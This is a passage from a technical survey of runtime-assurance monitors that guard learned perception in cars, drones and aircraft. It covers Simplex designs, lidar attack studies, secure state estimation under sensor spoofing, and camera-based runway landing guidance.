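Perception Simplex doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. Its proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove false detections. In simulation, the car sometimes braked for obstacles that weren't there.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex also brakes for real obstacles that are near the car's path but not in it, because the monitor has no information about where the lanes are. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tried to reduce this unnecessary braking in *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026) by letting the verified and unverified parts exchange information.

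In one approach, the monitor reports the missed obstacle to the driving software and requests a new plan. The monitor checks the new plan before the car follows it, and brakes if the plan is unsafe. This preserves the guarantee because every action the car takes is either one that the monitor has verified or the verified fallback.

The other direction is more controversial because the monitor uses the lane boundaries output by a learned function, and RTA designs normally prohibit a monitor from using learned outputs. The monitor brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and does nothing about anything further away.

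The researchers derived a rule that the monitor may not use any learned output that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, since one fault could then disable both. The monitor can use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's outputs. If only the obstacle detector fails, the monitor still has correct lanes and the original guarantee holds.

| System | Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Missed obstacle beside the lane |
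| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned driver alone | Collided in 10 of 10 runs | Finished 10 of 10 runs, in 10.5 s on average |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 1 of 10, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 7 of 10, in 15.1 s on average |

The researchers created the missed detections by recording the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They tested replanning separately, in another simulator whose planner could accept the monitor's information, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined the two directions of exchange.

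The gain in availability is large, but the guarantee relies on lane detection and obstacle detection being independent, which here means only that neither feeds the other. They still use the same sensor data, and in the tested driver they are parts of one network. A misleading scene could therefore make both fail together, and a false lane boundary might make an obstacle in the car's path appear to be in the next lane.

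When a lane error and an obstacle error occur together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex because the lane error can mislead its monitor. In Bansal and colleagues' formulas, let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error alone leads to a failure, *f*₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle error does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. If both errors occur, the chance of failure is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no monitor. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and place double failures outside the guarantee, which is reasonable if double failures are rare accidents. But if an attacker can choose a lane error that always misleads the monitor, *f*₃ is 1 and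 the monitor adds no protection when both errors occur.

### Safety controllers that receive false obstacles

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied what happens when a safety controller works but receives false information. They simulated two common controllers, an automatic emergency brake that triggers when the predicted time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds and a cruise control that keeps 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Both got their obstacle data from a learned lidar detector.

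The researchers altered the list of detected obstacles rather than reproducing any physical attack. They removed real obstacles, added false ones, gave wrong distances, or made detections flicker on and off, to imitate effects that earlier work had attributed to deceptive objects on the road.

Without these errors, the emergency brake came on in 6.1% of 720 runs, always for a real hazard. When the vehicle ahead on a highway vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. When a false obstacle appeared, the car made a needless emergency stop in 41.8% of highway runs. Most of the false obstacles that caused these stops lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Flickering detections made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

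The exact percentages call for some caution because the lowest time to collision in the error-free runs was reportedly 1.6 seconds, so a brake set to trigger at 1.2 seconds should never have activated in them. The rates also depend on how often and for how long the researchers injected each error, so they don't predict how often a real attack would succeed.

However, the mechanism is convincing. Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that the controllers "operate correctly according to their specifications while still producing unsafe behavior." A controller meets its specification if it brakes for an obstacle 1 second ahead and doesn't brake when its obstacle list is empty.

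When the vehicle made an emergency stop only after an obstacle appeared in three successive scans, needless stops fell by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but made journeys 6.8% longer. If a false obstacle stays in view, the three-scan rule only delays the response, as with the taxiing guard that waits for several bad images.

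The same rule would also slow Perception Simplex's reactions. With a lidar that scans ten times a second, waiting for two more scans adds 0.2 seconds, which would lower the simulated car's safe speed from 17.7 to 16.3 metres per second.

### A correct algorithm and a true input

The lidar attack study did not test Perception Simplex, whose monitor reads the lidar's measurements directly instead of relying on a learned detector's list of objects. An object whose shape confuses a neural network is still solid, so the geometric algorithm will find it if the three conditions hold. Perception Simplex is therefore a strong defence against attacks that deceive only the learned detector.

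Perception Simplex does not protect against false lidar data. As with the Collins proofs, its guarantee no longer applies once an attacker makes one of its conditions false. Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude lidar spoofing, in which an attacker creates false reflections, and note that some unusual surfaces can also violate the condition. Isolating the monitor's software, as Nesti and colleagues did on their rover, keeps malicious code away from it but does not correct false distance measurements.

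Adding the lidar check makes it harder for an attacker to cause a missed detection, because they have to hide the same obstacle from both the check and the learned detector. But it also gives them a new way to force a trip, since they only need the check to report an obstacle that the learned detector doesn't.

A designer could close part of the gap by treating a missing reflection as a possible obstacle wherever the lidar should have detected the ground. An object that returns no reflections would then stop the vehicle instead of going unnoticed. But a puddle that reflects the pulses away might also stop it, and an attacker who could suppress reflections could easily force a stop. Adding a second kind of sensor, such as radar, would help more because the attacker would have to deceive both sensors consistently. Perception Simplex lists combining sensors as future work.

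### An air taxi that stops and hovers

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to an air taxi that lands vertically. A lidar under the aircraft scans the column of air below for obstacles, and the fallback is to stop and hover.

In simulation, the aircraft descended from 100 metres with an obstacle at 50 metres. It stopped safely when the obstacle was directly below it or 2 metres to one side, and landed normally when the obstacle was 3 metres to the side and out of its path. The researchers did not include a learned detector in the simulation. They assumed it had missed every obstacle, so the tests cover the fallback but not the comparison between the two detectors.

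They also made the speed limit depend on how hard the aircraft could brake at the time. A fixed limit has to be based on braking in strong wind with a full load and two failed engines, when the aircraft can decelerate at 1.34 metres per second squared. The aircraft's own estimate of its deceleration averaged 4.25, and using it shortened the landing by 34.2%. But the guarantee no longer holds if a gust or an engine failure suddenly weakens the braking, because the aircraft is already going too fast for its new limit.

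An obstacle in the middle of the landing pad needs an additional check, because the angle test assumes that its first point is on the ground. The monitor subtracts the lidar's distance reading from the aircraft's measured height above the pad. If the aircraft is 30 metres up and the lidar reads 29, something about a metre high is on the pad. If the measured height is a metre too low, the difference is zero, and only the angle test at the object's edges might still detect it. If the measured height is a metre too high, an empty pad appears to have an obstacle on it and the aircraft stops to hover.

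Once the obstacle disappears or the learned detector finds it, the aircraft continues landing. If neither happens, Bansal and colleagues say someone has to intervene, perhaps remotely. A persistent false obstacle could therefore leave the aircraft hovering above the pad on a limited battery while others wait to land.

### Which aircraft tasks have a simple check

Taxiing is the aircraft operation most like driving. With the same lidar and obstacle height, and the gentler braking of 2 metres per second squared used in the earlier examples, the formula gives a maximum safe taxiing speed of 9.2 metres per second. The limit falls to 6.3 metres per second in haze that cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres, and to 1.9 in dense fog, roughly a brisk walking pace.

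An airliner's monitor would have to measure height more carefully than a car's does. The wingtips of a Boeing 737 are about 18 metres from its centreline and several metres above the ground, so a low baggage cart might pass safely under a wing that would hit a truck. The monitor would also have to deal with moving traffic, because the guarantee doesn't cover a vehicle that is driving towards the aircraft.

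Other perception tasks vary widely in how well a simple measurement can check them:

| Task | Possible simple check |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting an obstacle on a taxiway | Lidar or radar geometry |
| Avoiding terrain | Position and a stored map, as in Auto GCAS |
| Measuring height above the runway | A radio altimeter |
| Following a painted centreline | None from shape alone, because paint is flat; satellite or inertial position, as in the Collins system |
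| Telling a runway from a parallel taxiway | None from shape alone; position and an airport map |
| Understanding a sign or a light signal | Probably none |

The tasks near the top involve detecting whether something is there or how far away it is, while those near the bottom involve interpreting what it means. Perception Simplex is simple because it does not attempt that interpretation.

Detection range is another limit. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs over 800 metres to stop. A lidar that reliably detects obstacles at 21 metres, or even at 100, cannot detect a vehicle on the runway early enough for the aircraft to stop before reaching it.

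### Flight without a safe stop

A stopped car usually stays safe without further perception, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop. Its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, such as a turn or a go-around, and the space it flies into must also be clear. At 70 metres per second with a bank of 25 degrees, an aeroplane turns with a radius of about 1.1 kilometres, so a monitor that checks only the space ahead can't determine whether the turn is safe.

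Small drones have already run into this problem. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used a shield with a depth camera to guard a learned drone pilot in simulated forests. In a trial of the first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. The camera's field of view was only 73 degrees, and most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the drone. Lee then gave the shield a 15-second memory of what the camera had seen. Lee also let it escape by retracing the drone's path, which was known to be clear, though an aeroplane has no equivalent manoeuvre.

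Over 180 simulated missions, the later version cut crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% and raised successful flights from 21.1% to 52.2%. But timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%, so a good part of the drop in crashes came from drones that ran out of time instead. The shield has no formal guarantee.

A fallback can adjust commands without taking over completely. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that changes a drone's command to a nearby safe one. The filter did this in 13.06% of control steps in complex simulated scenes. Frequent small corrections are less disruptive than frequent stops, but an attacker who can falsify the filter's data could use the corrections to steer the drone.

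Real flights show that a geometric check can work on a small aircraft. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, Del Cola, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) flew a drone with a neural network that estimates the collision risk of 256 possible manoeuvres and a separate geometric supervisor that blocks unsafe ones. The drone completed all 15 flights in moderate and dense forest and 12 of 15 in very dense undergrowth, where an earlier system had completed 5 of 15 comparable flights. The researchers also changed several other things, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisor. The supervisor does its own calculations but uses the same depth camera as the network, so its check is not fully independent.

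## A proof about monitors whose own measurements are attacked

If an attacker can falsify some of a monitor's measurements, the monitor's designer needs to know how much independent measurement is enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, by Yasser Al-Eryani, proves an exact answer for a simplified mobile phone network, not an aircraft. A learned function moves traffic between the network's cells, and a monitor has to hand over to a verified fallback before the load on any cell gets too high. Many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, so an attacker could buy handsets and use them to send false reports.

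### The model and the condition

The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as the load on each cell. For a taxiing aircraft, it might be the cross-track error and the heading error. At each step *k*, the state changes according to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *w*ₖ

where *u* is the command and *w* is a small disturbance. The monitor receives one number from each measurement channel:

*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ + *a*ₖ

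Here *v* is noise and *a* is whatever the attacker adds. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed and known, so the monitor can calculate what each unattacked channel would read for any given state. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to *q* channels and can make them read anything. The designer has to assume a value for *q*, and the monitor cannot identify which channels are under attack. The attacker also influences the learned function's commands. For the exact result, Al-Eryani assumes no noise and a monitor that reacts without delay.

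The condition is 2*q*-sparse observability, which means that the remaining channels can still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2*q* channels are removed. Some monitor that trips only when the system has really crossed the trigger threshold can keep the system safe against every attack of this kind if and only if this condition holds.

### Two channels and three channels

Suppose an aircraft is safe while it is within 5 metres of the centreline, and the monitor has two channels that each measure the cross-track error directly. One channel reads 0 metres and the other reads 6. The attacker may control one of them, so *q* is 1. Two situations fit these readings:

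- The aircraft is on the centreline, and the attacker has falsified the channel that reads 6.
- The aircraft is 6 metres off, and the attacker has falsified the channel that reads 0.

The monitor receives the same two numbers whether the aircraft is on the centreline or 6 metres off, so it has to make the same decision in both cases. Doing nothing misses the danger if the aircraft is 6 metres off, and tripping stops a safe aircraft if it is on the centreline. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a monitor that trips with probability *p* on these readings has a 1 − *p* chance of missing the danger in the first case and a *p* chance of stopping a safe aircraft in the second, and these always add up to 1.

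A better algorithm or a faster computer doesn't help either, because the readings don't contain the needed information. Earlier readings would expose a sudden jump from 0 to 6 metres, but the attacker can avoid detection by making the false channel imitate a slow drift, or by hiding a real drift.

A third independent channel shows which reading is correct. If it reads 0, the aircraft is on the centreline, because a true error of 6 metres would mean that two channels were false, and the attacker controls only one. If it reads 6, the aircraft is 6 metres off, for the same reason. A reading of 3 would prove that at least two channels were false, so the designer had underestimated the attacker.

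With direct measurements like these, the monitor needs at least 2*q* + 1 channels, which means three against one false channel and five against two. It has to tolerate the loss of 2*q* channels, even though the attacker controls only *q*, because the false readings can make an equal number of true ones unusable. For example, if two of four channels are false, the readings could be 0, 0, 6 and 6. Either pair could be the false one, so the monitor can't rely on any of the four.

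### The general proof

The same reasoning works for systems in which each channel measures some mixture of the state variables over time. Suppose two different states each fit the readings if at most *q* channels are false. Then at most 2*q* channels are false under one state or the other, and both states would produce the same readings on the rest. If the remaining channels determine the safety-relevant quantity, it has the same value in both states, and the monitor can act on that value as if there had been no attack.

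Now suppose the system fails the condition. Then the safety-relevant quantity can change in a way that shows up on only 2*q* channels. The attacker can take control of half of these channels and cancel the change there. The other half still register the change, but an attacker could produce exactly the same readings by attacking that half when the quantity has not changed. The monitor therefore cannot tell whether the change is real, as in the earlier example with one channel at 0 and another at 6.

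This half of the proof also assumes that the attacker can get the learned function to drive the system in the hidden direction. In one of Al-Eryani's networks, a ring of six cells, this was impossible when the learned function had only one or two controls, so the network was safe from the attack even though it failed the condition. Similarly, an attacker who can falsify an aircraft's position reading but can't make the aircraft drift has no real danger to hide.

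The attacker also needs an accurate model of the system. If the model is slightly wrong, the cancellation is imperfect and traces of the hidden change appear on uncompromised channels. These traces revealed the attack in 92% of trials when the attacker's model had a 1% error, and in 76% when the error was 0.5%.

The safety proof by Mehmood and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the decision module accepts only commands that can guarantee future safety. A module that works from a false state may not meet that assumption.

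### Secure state estimation

Al-Eryani's condition comes from secure state estimation, the problem of working out a system's true state when some of its sensors give false readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) starts from real attacks on industrial controls. In January 2000, for example, an attacker got into the sewage controls of Maroochy Shire in Queensland and released a million litres of sewage into a hotel's grounds, a park and a river.

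They proved that the state can be recovered despite any *q* false sensors if and only if every difference between two states shows up on more than 2*q* sensors. They also pointed out that error-correcting codes follow the same rule. A simple code sends each bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The two codewords differ in three places, so if one bit flips, the receiver can recover the message by taking the majority. The aircraft with three position channels tolerates one false channel in the same way.

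It follows that the false sensors must always be fewer than half. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that almost every linear system with *p* sensors can tolerate the most false ones this limit allows, ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉, which is one out of three or four and two out of five or six. They found that if any control law can stabilise the system despite the attacks, then the state can also be estimated despite them, so a clever controller can't avoid the problem of estimation.

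The ideal method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This is too slow to be practical for large systems, but it is feasible for an aircraft monitor, which has few channels. Eight channels, for example, contain only 28 pairs.

"Almost every" excludes systems with a special structure, and engineers often build such systems. By the formula, Al-Eryani's six-cell ring, which has eight channels, should tolerate three false ones. It tolerates only one, because the ring's symmetry keeps some changes from showing up in most of the channels. When Al-Eryani fitted a model of the ring to 400 samples of simulated data, an error of about 0.14% broke the model's symmetry and the calculation gave three, so an engineer who relied on the fitted model would have overestimated the system's resistance to attack.

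The safeguard is to measure how strongly a change shows up in the remaining channels, as well as whether it shows up at all. This strength, the margin, barely changed with the change of model, from 0.0757 to 0.0766. With a minimum margin of 0.001, the fitted model produced the correct answer of one.

Al-Eryani goes beyond the older work by showing that the monitor doesn't need the full state. The ring tolerates one false channel if the monitor has to protect every cell separately, two if only one cell matters for safety, and three if only the total load matters. Similarly, a monitor that enforces a limit on cross-track error doesn't need to determine how far along the taxiway the aircraft is, but it does need the heading if it predicts where the aircraft would stop.

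### Channels that the attacker cannot reach

So far, any *q* of the channels could be false, but designers can often say which channels an attacker could falsify. In a mobile network, for example, some counters are inside the base station, where someone who only owns handsets cannot falsify them. If the trusted channels determine the safety-relevant quantity on their own, the monitor can ignore the others, however many of them the attacker controls.

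With two trusted counters as far apart as possible, the six-cell ring tolerated one false handset channel out of six. With the two counters in neighbouring cells, it tolerated two. With three trusted counters, it tolerated all six. Al-Eryani warns that a different network could reverse the effect of placement, so designers should calculate it for their own system.

For a taxiing aircraft, the trusted channel might be a sealed sensor that follows a cable buried under the centreline. If an attacker with paint and a radio transmitter can't affect that sensor, the monitor can work without the camera or the satellite receiver. This would protect the aircraft only at airports that had installed the cable.

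Authentication doesn't make a channel trustworthy in this sense. A handset can accurately report a poor connection that its owner created on purpose, and the message will pass every cryptographic check. A camera's picture of a misleading marking will pass them too.

### A monitor that acts on every consistent position

A system that fails the condition can still be safe if its designer accepts unnecessary trips. Al-Eryani proposes a monitor that works out every state consistent with the readings and trips if any is past the threshold. As long as the attacker controls at most *q* channels, the true state is always one of these states, so the monitor never misses a danger, however few channels it has.

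With readings of 0 and 6 metres and a threshold of 5, this monitor trips. With readings of 0 and 2 metres, it leaves the learned function in control because both positions are safe. To stop an aircraft that is on the centreline, an attacker therefore has to shift a reading by more than 5 metres. A monitor that trips whenever its channels disagree would stop the aircraft in both cases, so the attacker would only need to make the readings differ.

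Al-Eryani simulated five monitors under the same attack on the six-cell ring, in which a deviation of more than 1 is unsafe:

| Monitor | Largest deviation | Trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on one consistent state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits a single state to all channels by least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Trips when the consistent states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Acts on all consistent states | 0.580 | Step 13 |
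| Acts on all consistent states, but as they were at the start of its data | 18.5 | Step 18 |

For the monitor that acted on one state, the estimated deviation shrank steadily while the actual deviation grew, passing the limit at step 16. The commonly used least-squares monitor underestimated the deviation but still tripped in time. This is weak evidence in its favour, since the attack targeted a different kind of monitor.

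The last row shows the error from using old data. A monitor that needs several successive readings to work out the state first gets the state at the time of the first reading, and must then calculate forward to the present. An aircraft drifting sideways at 0.3 metres per second moves 3 metres in 10 seconds, so a monitor that skipped this calculation could be wrong by more than half of the 5-metre limit.

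When the state is uncertain, the controller could look for a command that is safe in every state that fits the readings, instead of responding with a trip. If these states put the aircraft 4 metres to the left or 4 metres to the right of the centreline, steering right is safe in one case and dangerous in the other, but continuing straight ahead is safe in both if the aircraft is pointing along the taxiway. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) shows that only a finite number of states fit the readings, and so need to be checked, if the remaining channels determine the state after the loss of any *q* channels, rather than any 2*q*.

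Listing all of these states can take a lot of computing. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) avoids the list by calculating a conservative bound that covers every state on it. But the resulting command departs further from the learned controller's command, so an attacker can interfere with normal operation more easily.

### An attacker who moves the aircraft itself

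Better measurements cannot prevent a forced trip if the attacker really moves the system past the threshold, for example with a marking that misleads the steering network.

Al-Eryani simulated an attacker of this kind, whose devices placed real extra load on one cell. The monitor received true measurements and tripped correctly. The fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five, which was more load than the fallback could handle. Since the sensors were accurate, the remedy in such a case is a stronger fallback or a learned function that is harder to mislead.

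### Monitors with known error rates

Other researchers have modelled imperfect monitors by treating their errors as random. Al-Eryani describes a 2026 article in *Neurocomputing* in which Sylvester Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with measured rates of missed detections and false alarms and a measured distribution of delays. Kaczmarek uses these figures to derive a limit on the risk of failure over a given period. As a simple example, if a monitor misses one hazard in 1,000 at random and a fleet meets 100 hazards a year, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 10%.

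Such a limit can cover glare, electrical noise and worn parts, but not the attack on the aircraft with two channels, because an attacker can produce the readings of 0 and 6 metres every time.

A risk limit can include a term for faults that differ from past data. For a monitor calibrated on *n* examples, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the limit

P(missed detection) ≤ *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV

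where *δ* is the miss rate that the designer aims for. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in service differ from those in the calibration data. It is 0 if the two follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. With *δ* at 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% as long as nothing changes. An attacker who creates only situations that the calibration data never contained raises TV to 1, and the formula then allows a miss every time.

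Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* does consider an attacker in its design for a lunar rover. The attacker fully knows the rover's perception software and can alter up to 2% of the points in each three-dimensional scan, but cannot access the safety supervisor. This leaves out an attacker who can falsify the sensor data that the supervisor's rules depend on, including the rule that keeps the predicted time to collision above 2 seconds.

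### Whether the result applies to aircraft

The negative half of the theorem applies to aircraft almost unchanged. If two situations produce the same readings, no monitor can tell them apart, whether or not the motion is linear. Noise doesn't change this, because adding the same noise to identical readings leaves them identical. So if a monitor has only two position channels and an attacker may control either one, its designer has to choose which kind of failure to risk.

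The positive half needs more care because a linear model only approximates the aircraft's motion. An aircraft rolling at speed *v* with heading error *θ* moves sideways at *v* sin *θ*, but a linear model replaces sin *θ* with *θ*. The difference is about 0.1% at 5 degrees and nearly 5% at 30 degrees. A linear model is therefore good enough for gentle taxiing at a steady speed, but not for a sharp turn, and neither formula describes a skid.

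*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear motion and replaces the switch with a filter that adjusts commands. The filter keeps the system safe if the system can tolerate the loss of any 2*q* channels. If it can tolerate the loss of only any *q*, safety depends on whether a suitable command always exists, which is generally hard to verify in advance.

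The guarantee still holds in a weaker form when the measurements are noisy. Suppose three channels measure the cross-track error to within 0.5 metres and an attacker controls one of them. A position is consistent with the readings only if it is within 0.5 metres of at least two of them, and at least one of those two comes from a channel the attacker doesn't control. That reading is also within 0.5 metres of the true position, so every consistent position is within 1 metre of the true one. A monitor that trips when any consistent position is more than 5 metres from the centreline will therefore never stop an aircraft that is within 4 metres of it, whatever the attacker does to the one channel.

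Al-Eryani proves a general version of this. If the learned function must keep control up to a deviation of *τ*₀ and the monitor trips at *τ*, the system needs

margin ≥ 2*v̄* / (*τ* − *τ*₀)

where *v̄* is the largest possible noise. In the three-channel example, the margin is 1 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.5 / (5 − 4), which is also 1, so the system only just qualifies. If the noise were 2 metres, the monitor could promise not to stop the aircraft only within 1 metre of the centreline, which is hardly more than ordinary wandering. With two channels the margin is zero, so not even very precise sensors would qualify.

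Real noise has no strict maximum, so the monitor has to discard states that fit the readings badly, with a small chance of discarding the true one. It can then guarantee only that it will rarely miss a danger, not that it never will. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) studies the estimation problem itself with noisy sensors.

A more serious obstacle is that the theorem limits the number of false channels, but an attacker may be able to corrupt several with one action. Suppose the monitor has a camera on each wing and a satellite receiver, and its designer has allowed for one false channel. The aircraft is 6 metres off the centreline, but a misleading marking makes both cameras read 0. Only a position of 0 fits at least two channels, so the monitor rejects the satellite reading and leaves the network in control. If the designer had counted the two cameras as one channel, the monitor would have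 treated 6 metres as possible and tripped.

The proof still works if we replace channels with groups of channels that a single action can corrupt. To tolerate an attacker corrupting any one group, the monitor must be able to determine the safety-relevant quantity after any two groups are removed. If each group measures the quantity directly, this requires three groups with no common weakness. The three position monitors in the Collins system do not meet this requirement, because the satellite and inertial monitors may take their starting positions from the vision monitor.

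The assumption that the attacker always controls the same channels also suits aircraft less well. Fawzi and colleagues justify it on the grounds that an attacker usually needs much longer to gain control of a sensor than the monitor needs to estimate the state. But an aircraft may roll past a marking in a few seconds, and radio interference can start and stop at any time. If a monitor uses the last 10 seconds of data, and the camera is wrong for the first five seconds and the satellite receiver for the last five, both channels contain false data even though only one was wrong at any moment. The designer then has to allow for two false channels. Al-Eryani notes that attackers who switch channels can defeat some systems that resist a fixed attack.

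A designer cannot derive the right *q* for a particular airport from a theorem. Al-Eryani's alternative is to limit how far an attacker can shift each reading instead of how many readings are false. The mobile network, where a deviation of 1 means overload, could tolerate a shift of about 0.13 on every handset channel at once. In the aircraft with two channels, the readings of 0 and 6 could never occur together if nobody could shift either reading by more than 2 metres. A designer might establish such a limit for a radio altimeter or a wheel sensor by analysing its physics. It would be much harder to establish one for a neural network, because nobody can test every marking that an attacker might paint.

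## Learned runway guidance with a go-around as the fallback

A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitor trips, but an aircraft on approach has to keep flying. Its usual fallback is a go-around, in which it abandons the landing and climbs to try again or divert. The best-documented learned system for this phase is a camera-based landing aid from Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company that tested it in flight with the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Daedalean and EASA had already used the system as an example in their joint reports on neural networks.

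### From a camera image to a position

A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network searches each image for runways, and conventional software tracks them from image to image. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the system crops the image around it, shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network. This network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the position of the point where its edges would meet in the distance. It also estimates how uncertain they are.

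An ordinary program converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a wide runway far away looks the same as a narrow one nearby. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of the aircraft's motion, then smooths the result. The final output includes the aircraft's deviation from the desired glide path.

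The system works in daylight with at least 4 kilometres of visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, and no lower than 100 feet. An aircraft flying at 130 knots covers that stretch in 47 seconds. A pilot or another system then has to complete the landing. Balduzzi and colleagues consider both showing the guidance to a pilot on a display and using it to steer an autopilot with no human involved.

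### What checks the network

One check uses a rough position from satellite and inertial sensors to test whether the aircraft is in the region where the system should work. Another tests whether the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness are in their normal ranges. A third check relies on the second network being made up of four networks, trained from different starting points. It combines how much their outputs differ with their estimated uncertainties into one score, and rejects the image if the score is too high.

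Balduzzi and colleagues tested this score on real runway images and on images that the first network had mistaken for runways. Their recall and precision figures seem to refer to accepted images, judging by how they change with the threshold. If so, the check accepted 96.4% of the real runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were real. A looser threshold accepted 99.1% of the real runway images, but only 87.6% of the images it accepted were real.

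This shows that the check can usually distinguish a runway from something else, but not that it would detect a misleading marking on a real runway. The four networks might all make the same error there, as five versions of TaxiNet sometimes did.

When an image is rejected, the software extrapolates the aircraft's position for a short time and stops the guidance if no usable image arrives. A separate function then uses the last known position to decide whether to abort the landing. A pilot on board can still land by looking out of the window. Without a pilot, a higher-level system has to use another landing method or go around.

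### Flight tests in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA staff on board. Daedalean had not finished the monitor that detects unusual images, so it was off during the tests. The flights therefore provide evidence about the guidance but little about the monitors.

The guidance was mostly good. On the first approach it stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. But the tests also produced several instructive failures:

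- On two approaches with deliberately abrupt turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. Its computer was slow and searched for runways only every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches to a runway that was not in the training data, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked onto the right one. Its stated uncertainty was very high, and it gave no guidance.
- While flying between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
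- On one approach it underestimated its distance and height because the runway's width in the database was slightly wrong.

The last failure is the hardest to detect from the image, because the image is normal and all four networks can be right about the outline. If the database lists a 33-metre-wide runway as 30 metres wide, every distance comes out 9% too short, and an aircraft at 200 feet gets a reading of 182 feet.

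Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of their error statistics because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. The Kalman filter is designed for errors that average out to zero, so a consistent error passes through it and will probably recur on the next approach to the same runway. An attacker's marking would cause the same kind of error.

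### Checking the outline against the real runway

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) developed a check that uses the runway's known shape. Their network locates the runway's four corners in the image, which gives eight numbers. The aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, which leaves two numbers' worth of information for checking. Daedalean's six numbers correspond exactly to one position and attitude, so they leave no information for checking.

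The check first finds the position and attitude that best fit the four corners. It then calculates where the corners would appear from there, and measures the mismatch with the network's estimates, relative to their stated uncertainties. Satellite receivers use a similar method to detect a faulty satellite. If the errors are as random as the network's uncertainties imply, the mismatch exceeds a value *x* with probability

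P = e^(−*x*/2)

A designer who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 images would therefore set the threshold at 13.8.

In a test on recorded predictions, Valentin and colleagues shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres. No aircraft position could then fit all four corners, so the mismatch was clearly larger than for normal predictions.

But if the wrong corners look like the same runway seen from a different place, there is no mismatch. For small errors, six of the eight independent ways to misplace the corners are equivalent to a change in the aircraft's position or attitude, so the check can't detect them. Random errors will usually show up to some extent in the other two, but an attacker's errors don't have to. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely if the correlation is perfect. A height from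 a radio altimeter could expose some of these errors, because it doesn't come from the image.

Combining monitors catches more errors but also rejects more good images. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together for runway detection on 2,212 synthetic images. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard. The monitors caught just under half of these errors but also rejected 39% of the images the detector had got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

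Fog made the problem worse. In simulated fog of medium severity, the detector was still right on 74% of images, but the monitor that checks image properties such as brightness rejected 79% of all images. Degrading the camera's view may therefore be enough to trip the monitor.

### Seventeen seconds from 200 feet

At 130 knots on a 3-degree glide path, an aircraft descends about 11.5 feet a second, so 200 feet of height lasts about 17 seconds. A go-around has to fit into that time, with some height left at the end. The lowest height at which the first sign of trouble can appear is

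*h* = *h*₀ + *w*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *w*²/2*a*

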